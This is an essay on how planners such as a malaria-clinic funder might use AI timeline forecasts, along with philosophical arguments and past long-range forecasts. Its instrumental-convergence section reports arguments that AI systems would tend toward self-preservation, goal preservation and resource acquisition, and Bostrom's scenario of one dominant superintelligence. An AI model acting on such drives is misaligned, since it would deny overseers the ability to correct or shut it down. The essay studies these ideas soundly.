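# Can people outside AI plan for a world transformed by AI?

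## What planners need from a forecast of an AI-transformed world

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related but distinct idea, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. If either arrives within the next few decades, its effects will reach far beyond the software industry, to malaria programmes, campaigns for farm animals and government budgets. The people who run them are rarely AI specialists, yet they commit money for ten or twenty years at a time. Whether they can plan for such a world depends on which of its features anyone can forecast, how far ahead, and how relevant those forecasts are to their decisions.

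### A funder's choice

A funder with one grant to make could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which begin to prevent malaria within weeks and wear out in about three years, or pay for rural clinics, which need fifteen years of building, training and staffing before they repay their cost. Suppose that in a world much like today's, the clinics would do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Suppose also, as a crude simplification, that the clinics would do no good if transformative AI arrived within those fifteen years, because something cheaper would have replaced them. If the probability of AI arriving that soon is *p*, the clinics' expected good per dollar is 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times that of the nets, so they are the better buy if *p* is below one third.

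So she needs to know how likely the change is before about 2041. She also needs to know its size, because an AI boom on the scale of electrification might change how clinics keep records and read scans, while a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might do away with the clinics themselves. And she needs to know whether it would raise or lower the need for clinics, which the crude assumption leaves out. If software took over diagnosis, a nurse in a small clinic could treat patients who now travel to a hospital, and the early arrival of powerful AI would be a reason to build more clinics.

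She should also ask whether a different answer would change what she does. If the clinics are *k* times as good as the nets in an unchanged world, she should switch to nets once *p* passes 1 − 1/*k*. If *k* is 3, the switching point is two thirds, so she should choose the clinics whether the true chance is 10% or 50%. If *k* is 1.1, it is about 9%, so she should choose the nets under almost any forecast that gives transformation by AI a serious chance. Better forecasts help her only when the plausible values of *p* fall on both sides of the switching point.

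In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, moved its proactive effort to helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its stated reasons were that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that few people had worked on reducing them. Knowing that AGI is plausible by a certain date can be enough for a decision like that, but a funder who would choose differently depending on whether the probability is above or below one third needs a numerical estimate.

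### The 2025 forum exchange

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025) appeared in January 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It described a community split between people who worked on AI safety because they expected transformative AI and people who worked on other causes as though it were not coming. Häberli wanted those in global health and animal welfare to assume that AI would probably reshape the world within ten to fifteen years, and to ask whether their projects would still work.

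The assumption matters a great deal in some fields and hardly at all in others. A commenter called Denkenberger thought that in climate work it favoured adapting to disasters in the next couple of decades over cutting emissions. Vasco Grilo replied with the example of a project that promotes electrically stunning shrimp. He estimated that the project would keep half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years, and he rated it some 64,000 times as cost-effective as the best-known global health charities. That rating depends heavily on how one weighs the suffering of shrimp, but anyone who accepts it doesn't need an AGI forecast to choose between the project and those charities.

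Another commenter, Forumite, doubted the premise, arguing that clever people have often made bold predictions that failed, such as those in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, and that capital markets did not seem to expect an imminent transformation. Häberli replied that many people's views now rested less on abstract argument than on observable trends in AI capabilities and investment. He later added that he was defending a limited claim, that AI would change the world significantly and relatively soon. A world remade by superintelligence seemed to him less likely and harder to foresee.

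On 28 January a commenter named DPiepgrass wrote that nobody can expect individuals in global health to predict how the whole world will change, so they need qualitative and quantitative models of the transformation from somewhere else. DPiepgrass then made three brief claims without giving evidence for any of them.

One forecast is that outcomes range from human extinction through various dystopias to utopia. This is hard to dispute, but a planner can do little with it until someone attaches probabilities. If extinction or utopia were more likely than not within the next fifteen years, the funder should favour whatever brings benefits soonest, since her clinics would be of little use in either world. If the chance of either were one in ten, most of her planning would concern worlds that still have patients, staff shortages and budgets, and the details of those worlds would matter.

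DPiepgrass also held that many effects are "relatively predictable, especially in the near term". Testing this requires defining "near" in years and checking how forecasts over that span have turned out. Specialists can measure some effects of present tools. Häberli pointed to a trial of an AI mathematics tutor, delivered over WhatsApp, with 637 students in Ghana. A quarter of them had dropped out after eight months. Among the rest, students with the tutor had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, against 2.12 in the control group. This is useful evidence about an existing tool, but someone paying for a school building also needs to know whether AI teachers will outperform human ones while the building is still in use, and a trial of today's tutor cannot settle that.

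DPiepgrass also thought that specialists would reason better about their own fields after learning what broad changes "superforecasters (or whoever)" can predict. Superforecasters are people who have earned the title through unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions over months to a few years. Organisers score each probability against what happened, and entrants don't need expertise in the subject. Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI or to forecasts that run for decades. Dividing the work this way also requires them to know something about AI's broad effects that a health economist, for example, does not, and to express it in quantities she can use in her own models.

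### The panel and its forecasts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions every month to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents LEAP as a remedy for a debate with many bold claims but few testable ones. The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answer the questions.

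Forecasters can agree on the direction of a change without giving planners a usable estimate of its size. In one of its early questions to the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median expert said 25%, the highest quarter of experts gave 50%, and the lowest quarter gave 10%. Superforecasters expected 45%. A health funder could conclude that AI will matter to drug discovery, but a range of 10% to 50% is too wide for a budget.

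Superforecasters were unusually bullish on that question. Over the first three rounds of LEAP, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. A planner who consults superforecasters instead of AI experts will therefore often get similar forecasts, though this agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts are accurate.

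### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that LEAP's panellists gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, while the superforecasters' median year was 2047. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, expects powerful systems much sooner. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI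 for their work. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", the group's version of AGI, will arrive before 2028, as quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
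| LEAP, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
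| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, November 2026 (quoted by Zvi) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Different definitions explain only part of the gap; the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. A superhuman researcher could exist while AI still did poorly at law or accounting, so it should arrive before AGI. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match the best humans, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile, and it is still forecast decades sooner. LEAP's requirements on price and commercial availability could add some delay, but hardly twenty years.

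They also make different assumptions. A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress by 2030, while an unconditional forecast weights all possibilities by their probability. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not recognise AGI this century. Multiplying the published figures gives a rough unconditional probability of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050, passing 50% only in the later 2050s. The product of two medians is not exactly the panel's median view, but it is close enough for planning. The AI Futures dates are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for government intervention. A planner who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would therefore need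 later dates.

New evidence has appeared since LEAP's panellists answered. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates largely because of this report. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary after four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam reads the situation differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing figures from inside OpenAI. There, the length of real research tasks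 that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his figures do not directly contradict METR's.

The clinic funder's grant depends on which forecast she uses. LEAP's figures put the chance of AGI by 2041 at roughly a quarter, below the one-third chance at which she would switch from building the clinic to buying nets, so she builds. On the AI Futures figures, even the low end of the range for 2028 is above one third, so she buys nets. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and warns against both kinds of commitment. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails without a fallback when AI takes longer.

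AGI may not be the right event for her to watch, because the risk to her clinics comes from changes outside the laboratory. In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank against that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave 35% and superforecasters gave 31.5% to the two highest levels, which start at a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture and so correspond roughly to transformative AI. Those averages fall on either side of one third, and her one third came from invented numbers, so she can't use the survey to make this choice. It also contains nothing about clinics. For that she would need conditional forecasts from her own field, such as how many children will die of malaria in 2040 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and how many if it doesn't.

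## Arguments about whether such a world can be predicted at all

The clinic funder needs conditional forecasts from her own field, but some thinkers have argued that even a skilled forecaster could not, in principle, make them well. They reason that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it, and that people may be unable to follow minds much more capable than their own. Others reply that some features of a transformed world are foreseeable even if most details are not.

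### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against predicting history. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that scientific laws of history let us predict its next stages, as Marxists predicted the fall of capitalism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes his argument. Popper argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, even with a scientific theory of history.

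The argument depends on a claim about scientific knowledge, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", which Popper thought convincing in itself. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed to have a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

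If AI systems come to do much of the world's research, new knowledge will influence events even more than it did in Popper's day, and his argument will apply to more of the future. But he may have proved less than he thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that his key claim is true only by definition, because he counts as future knowledge only what nobody knows yet. People can still foresee roughly what others will learn. At the start of the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book in *Historical Laws*, also thought Popper had announced the collapse of historicism too soon.

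Coarse forecasts are therefore still possible. A health funder can expect better malaria vaccines by 2041 without knowing what will be in them, but it is harder to predict how much better they will be, because that depends on the discovery itself. Popper's conclusion also applies to developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. Everyone who will be fifteen or older at the end of 2041 will have been born by the end of 2026, so a planner can estimate a district's adult population much more confidently than she can estimate what its doctors will know.

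Popper himself exempted conditional forecasts from his argument. He wrote that economists could go on testing their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani defends this reading against Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper, who had called all predictions about people prophecies. Masrani quotes social laws that Popper had phrased as prohibitions, for example that you cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and reduce the cost of living at the same time. An epidemiologist makes a conditional forecast when she estimates malaria deaths in 2040 on the assumption that a vaccine of 80% efficacy reaches most children by 2035. She takes the discovery as given and works out its effects. The funder can use this estimate but still needs a probability that the vaccine will arrive, and Popper's argument applies to that probability.

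Conditional laws can fail too. Popper also listed the claim that you cannot have full employment without inflation, yet in 2019 the United States had unemployment of about 3.5% and inflation below 2%. Popper did not vouch for the evidence behind his examples, and several of them assume an economy in which people work for wages. A planner who relied on them would have to ask whether they would still hold once AI could do most jobs.

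### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought prediction would fail for a different reason. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before they take it. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, and then designed better machines, would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He called this point the Singularity, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

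Under Popper's argument, people can still understand a discovery once someone has made it. If Vinge is right, they might not understand it even then. Conditional forecasts may then fail too, because nobody could say what would happen if superhuman minds ran the economy.

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both disputed the claim in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge had compared humans trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, while humans can reason abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. He thought the future would be uncertain in the usual way, perhaps somewhat more so, but not impossible to predict.

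Bostrom called unpredictability "a very strong claim", because it means that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity. If so, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell where present actions would lead. The claim could be discouraging and still true, but the argument is a problem for anyone who accepts the claim and also hopes to influence what follows the Singularity. Vinge himself wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions.

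The argument continued on an email list, and *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves part of it. Hal Finney argued that even insects predict some human behaviour. Butterflies flee from people as they do from other large animals, and lice and cockroaches live off us very successfully without understanding anything about us. He concluded that humans might likewise predict simple things about far greater minds. The example is less reassuring than it seems, because insects acquired their instincts through natural selection, which killed those whose instincts were wrong, and a butterfly's instinct to flee gave it no protection from pesticides.

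During this exchange Vinge settled on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. For planning purposes he distinguished three cases: no Singularity, a hard (very rapid) takeoff and a soft (gradual) one. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Without a Singularity, the clinic funder could run her clinics for their full life. In a soft takeoff they might treat patients for years before her models failed, but a hard takeoff could come before the first nurses had qualified.

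### Today's institutions in tomorrow's world

Planners can also go wrong by imagining one large change and assuming everything else stays the same. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, accused some animal advocates of doing this when they expected AGI to solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells while farm lobbies continued to use the law to block its sale. Dickens thought these expectations were inconsistent because AGI could also campaign and draft policy, so a system that transformed meat production would transform politics as well. The advocates had acknowledged that institutions might change but assumed existing ones so that they could say something practical, and Dickens answered that predicting no change "is still a prediction".

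A health planner makes the same mistake if she assumes that AI will diagnose every disease by 2041 but budgets for a ministry that hires nurses on today's pay scales. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog essay by someone who expects no upheaval within the next few years but possibly a profound one within fifty, lists some economic assumptions that very advanced AI and robots would overturn. At present, the labour supply grows slowly, skills take years to teach, and change can go no faster than people can adapt. If anyone could copy a nurse's skills in seconds, the funder could no longer assume that her clinics would need fifteen years to repay their cost.

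Dickens also claimed that only two futures were plausible: AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. Several commenters on the essay thought he had ignored futures between these two. One, Hodz, described AI that replaces all programmers but cannot manage laboratory work, investigative journalism or personal care. Dickens replied that coding and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI development, so AI would soon be able to do the remaining jobs too. Hazo asked why people who survived into such a world with their present tastes would stop wanting meat from animals. Another commenter, titotal, thought Dickens was too confident because he assumed that superintelligent AI would build every technology anyone has proposed. According to titotal, someone in 1965 would have been confused by a future in which people had immensely powerful pocket computers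 but had never travelled beyond the Moon.

Dickens's reply to Hodz depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development, and METR's and Naam's figures suggest different answers. Whatever the speed, a planner can apply his point about consistency by listing the institutions her plan needs and asking whether AI as powerful as she assumes would leave them in place.

### Predicting the win without the moves

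Dickens thinks some things about AGI can be predicted. He says that nobody can foresee its strategies, and compares it to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whom anyone could beat if they could foresee his moves. But he predicts that AGI will speed up nearly all kinds of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made the general point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could predict that Garry Kasparov would beat a weaker player without being able to predict his moves. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city expects to arrive, even though he cannot guess the turns.

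Chess ratings can be used to calculate a player's expected score against an opponent, but they give no information about which moves either player will make. Under the Elo system, a player with a rating advantage of D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For an advantage of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player might win 91 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18.

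Chess has rules that define a win, however, and the visitor knew where his friend was driving. A planner who expects AI systems to achieve their goals also has to know what those goals are. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the most powerful systems will try to eradicate malaria and a 40% chance that they will pursue something else and leave the disease as it is. Suppose also that they succeed at whatever they pursue 91% of the time. Her probability of eradication is then 0.6 × 0.91, or about 55%. If their advantage over the obstacles grew from 400 Elo points to 800, their success rate would rise to 99%, but her forecast would rise only to 59%. If instead the chance that they try to eradicate malaria fell from 60% to 30%, her forecast would drop to 27%. The numbers are invented, and no Elo rating exists for malaria control, but the example illustrates that confidence in an AI's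 abilities doesn't help a planner much if she is unsure of its aims.

Bostrom proposed a way round this in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argued that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they blundered, and the power to make the world conform to them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and expect the world to end up in whichever state best satisfies one of those values. He admitted that this state might be hard to work out even if the forecaster knew the value. The method also assumes that developers can give an AI the values they intend, and Dickens thinks they are very far from being able to.

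### Means that serve many goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, so people could expect some of an AI's behavior without knowing its goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to cure malaria could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could finish if someone switched it off.

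The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more options open, but not generally towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. Planners therefore should not treat everything on the list as equally certain, though the result doesn't settle how actual systems will behave, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random.

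Where convergence holds, it supports forecasts about inputs. An energy ministry could plan for data centres to use more electricity without knowing the goals of the AI systems inside them. Convergence helps the clinic funder less, because demand for electricity could be high whether malaria is cured or neglected.

### Physical limits and competition

Physical limits apply to every agent, whatever it wants. Gregory Benford, a physicist who contributed to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, remarked that even those who passed through the Singularity would not fly faster than light. Another contributor, the philosopher Max More, made a point more useful to planners, that very fast thinkers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If regulators want to see whether a vaccine protects toddlers through three malaria seasons, the trial takes three years however quickly an AI designed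 the vaccine. A funder can use such delays to work out the earliest date a new treatment could arrive, unless regulators come to accept a faster kind of evidence.

Limits rule out some outcomes but leave many others possible. Dickens expected superhuman AI to develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes, on the grounds that both are possible in theory. Human travel to Mars was also possible in theory in 1965, and titotal's comment is a reminder that cost and practical difficulty can delay a possible technology for a very long time.

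Competition narrows the range further. Vinge argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Bostrom thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, because each would have to use its resources efficiently to keep up. But he suspected there might be only one. A single dominant AI would face no such pressure, so a forecaster would again need to know its goals.

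### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to apply standard social science to a transformed world. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls such a model an em, short for emulation, and asks what economics, physics and other established fields imply about a society of ems.

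Hanson derives his main predictions from simple economics. A firm can copy an em that is good at its job, and will keep doing so as long as each new copy earns more than its hardware and energy cost. Wages therefore fall until they barely cover those costs. Humans cannot live on such wages, so they depend on investments and other property. Because firms copy the best workers, most ems descend from a few hundred people. And because labour can be manufactured as easily as machines, the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two, although to ems running at a thousand times human speed it would feel like many lifetimes.

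Much of this is strange enough to satisfy Dickens, but the reasoning is ordinary. Hanson keeps the theory that competition pushes prices down to costs, and drops the assumption that people take twenty years to raise and educate. A planner can do the same by asking which of her assumptions are theories that might hold in many kinds of society and which are only facts about the present one.

Hanson's critics drew different conclusions from the same premise. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, argued that the people who made ems would select them for extreme docility, making them more like obedient slaves than workers in a labour market. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought that Hanson had not followed his own logic far enough, and that competition would lead firms to alter ems until little human was left in them. Since informed readers disagreed this much, standard social science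 evidently leaves many of the details open.

The premise now looks unlikely, because AI systems trained on data have advanced far faster than brain emulation. Hanson's conclusion about wages might still hold, since it depends on workers being cheap to copy, as software that did a person's job would also be. His chapters on em friendship, sex and retirement depend on ems having human minds, so they are of little use to someone planning for the kind of AI that companies are building now.

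### The price of detail

A scenario with many parts is much less likely to come true in full than any one of its parts. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But there is about a 93% chance that at least eight hold, so the scenario would probably be mostly right. A planner whose decision depends on only one step has a 90% chance of being right about it, but that falls to about 35% if she needs all ten.

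The arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, and in forecasts about AI they rarely are. A halt to AI progress, for example, could make all ten fail. The full scenario's chance could be as high as 90%, if the steps always held or failed together, or as low as zero, if no two ever failed together, because then one of the ten would fail every time.

A coarse outcome may also come about in several ways. The clinics might lose their purpose because of a vaccine, a way of eliminating mosquitoes, or cheap diagnosis and treatment at home. If these were independent and each had a 35% chance, at least one would happen about 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³). The funder could then be fairly sure that her clinics would become obsolete while doubting each account of how. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a detailed scenario in this spirit, in which ten thousand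 robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, build copies of themselves, and number ten trillion by 2075. The author expects reality to go differently, and tells the story only to show that AI could find ways around barriers such as permits and labour shortages.

### Differences between features

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom argued that predictability is a matter of degree and varies across features of the future. Someone who can rule out a single scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is more reasonable than another, has already predicted something. Some animal advocates now similarly look for "pockets of predictability."

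Bostrom also argued that more distant events are not always harder to predict. It may be difficult, he wrote, to guess where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to guess that she will have reached her destination after five. Over the longest timescales, he thought humanity was increasingly unlikely to stay near its present level of technology, because it would have more time either to die out or to advance far beyond that level.

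This is of little use to someone planning fifteen years ahead, who may be asking about the middle of the transition. Next year the clinics' patients will probably have much the same illnesses and see much the same kind of staff as they do now. For 2041, the funder can estimate how many adults will live in the district and the shortest time a vaccine trial could take. She has much less evidence for estimating what a nurse will earn, or whether a health ministry will still exist to pay nurses.

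## How long-range forecasts made before AI turned out

The funder can estimate how many adults will live in her district in 2041 far better than she can estimate what a nurse will earn there, and old forecasts show a similar pattern. Forecasters came close on some totals that change slowly, even decades ahead, but were worse at predicting how people would live. The evidence is patchy because few people wrote down long-range forecasts that can now be checked.

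### Keynes on his grandchildren

In 1930, as the Depression set in, the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He reasoned that capital growing by 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and he saw no reason for technical progress to stop.

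Keynes's forecast has about four years left to run and looks accurate so far. Output per person in Britain is roughly four and a half times its 1930 level. In the United States it is between five and eight times, depending on how statisticians adjust for changes in prices and products. His forecast was also more accurate than simple extrapolation. British output per person had roughly tripled over the century before he wrote, so extrapolation would have predicted another tripling, which is too low.

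Keynes also forecast a fifteen-hour working week, which he thought would be enough to satisfy most people's need to have something to do. Full-time workers in Britain worked about 47 hours a week in 1930 and work about 37 now. The average for all workers, including part-time ones and with holidays spread over the year, is about 29 hours in Britain, 35 in the United States and 26 in Germany.

Britain could have afforded the shorter week. If output fell in proportion to hours, cutting the average week from 29 hours to 15 would still leave people with about 2.3 times the output of 1930 (4.5 × 15/29). Instead, people took most of the gain as income. Keynes had recognised that the desire to be better off than others might be insatiable, but he expected it to matter less than the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have. He could not have listed the goods, from antibiotics to air travel,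 that later gave people new reasons to earn.

Keynes's income forecast did not require that list. Total output adds up thousands of products, so a boom in one industry can offset disappointing progress in another, and he needed only the overall growth rate. To predict working hours, he also had to know what people would want once they were rich. A health ministry in 1930 that believed his forecast of working hours would have planned to train three times as many doctors to cover the same shifts.

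Keynes set conditions on his forecast, including no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has since quadrupled. His income forecast still came true, which might mean that growth can withstand war and rapid population increase, or that he was lucky. One essay is not enough to tell which, especially one that people remember partly because its bold forecast was right.

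### Smith, Malthus and Ricardo

By 1930 Britain's economy had been growing steadily for a century. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote while that growth was beginning, so their position was closer to that of someone today who suspects a transformation has started.

Smith saw some of its causes. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he described ten men who divided the work of making pins and produced 48,000 a day, while an untrained man working alone might not have made twenty. But he thought a country would eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and situation allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low.

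Malthus put a similar limit into numbers in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount in the same time. After 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. He concluded that hunger, disease and late marriage would have to hold the population down long before then, and that most people would stay poor.

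Ricardo predicted in 1817 that as the population grew, farmers would have to cultivate worse land and grain would cost more. Employers would then have to pay higher money wages just to keep workers fed, landlords would collect higher rents, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He thought better machinery and farming could delay this but not prevent it.

Between 1801 and 1901 the population of Great Britain rose from about 10.5 million to 37 million, and output per person more than doubled. Steamships brought grain from the American prairies, coal supplied energy that had once required woodland and pasture, and late in the century couples began having fewer children even as they grew richer.

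The three men had good evidence for their view. For centuries wages had risen when plague reduced the population and fallen when it recovered. During their lifetimes British output per person grew by well under 1% a year, so even with perfect national accounts they could not have seen that a much larger change had begun. Today's planners face the same difficulty when they try to judge the eventual size of an AI transformation from economic statistics.

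Some of their contemporaries were more accurate. Malthus wrote his essay partly against the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who correctly predicted that better farming would feed more people from the same land and that people would choose to limit births. A planner in 1800 could have read this better forecast, but she had no track record to give her a reason to prefer it to Malthus's. Someone choosing between LEAP's dates for AGI and those of the AI Futures Project is in much the same position.

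### The world's population in 2000

In 1958 the United Nations published *The Future Growth of World Population*, whose middle projection for 2000 was just under 6.3 billion people. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the error after 42 years was under 3%. Demographers make such projections by starting with the number of people of each age, then using death rates to estimate how many survive and birth rates to estimate how many children are born. Everyone over 42 in 2000 was already alive in 1958, and birth and death rates usually change gradually, over decades.

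The regional figures were much less accurate. The same projection put Africa's population in 2000 at about 520 million, but it was actually about 810 million. For Europe and the Soviet Union together, it projected about 950 million people, and the actual figure was about 800 million. These errors partly cancelled in the world total, but anyone who had used the African figure to decide how many clinics to build would have planned for too few people.

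Even forecasts of total population could be wrong. In 1951 the United Nations projected that the world would have at most about 3.6 billion people in 1980, but it had 4.4 billion. Antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides had cut death rates faster than UN demographers expected. Population usually changes slowly, but these discoveries made it grow faster, a risk that follows from Popper's argument about new knowledge.

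A forecast of a slowly changing quantity can also look accurate because most of the predicted amount already existed when the forecast was made. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of about 53, and the actual rise was about 43, an error of nearly a quarter. A planner who has to provide for an increase, such as extra patients in a growing district, should judge forecasters by how well they predicted the increase.

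### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Examples like these prove little by themselves, since defenders and sceptics of long-range forecasting can both find ones that support their view. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser, who worked there, looked for more systematic evidence in studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts. He also commissioned a new study, but could learn little from any of them.

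Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964 someone predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This could mean a single vaccine against everything, one that protected against several diseases, or wide delivery of ordinary vaccines. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

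Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave each a 50% chance and badly if she gave each 90%. A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were, because anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser wanted to compare old forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight extrapolation of the trend, but the original studies seldom allowed it. Finally, the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check their answers.

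### Two verdicts on futurists

These problems explain much of a dispute that began in 2022. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded to people who dismissed forecasts about AI on the grounds that past futurists had a poor record. He had a stake in the dispute because he had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for accurate predictions.

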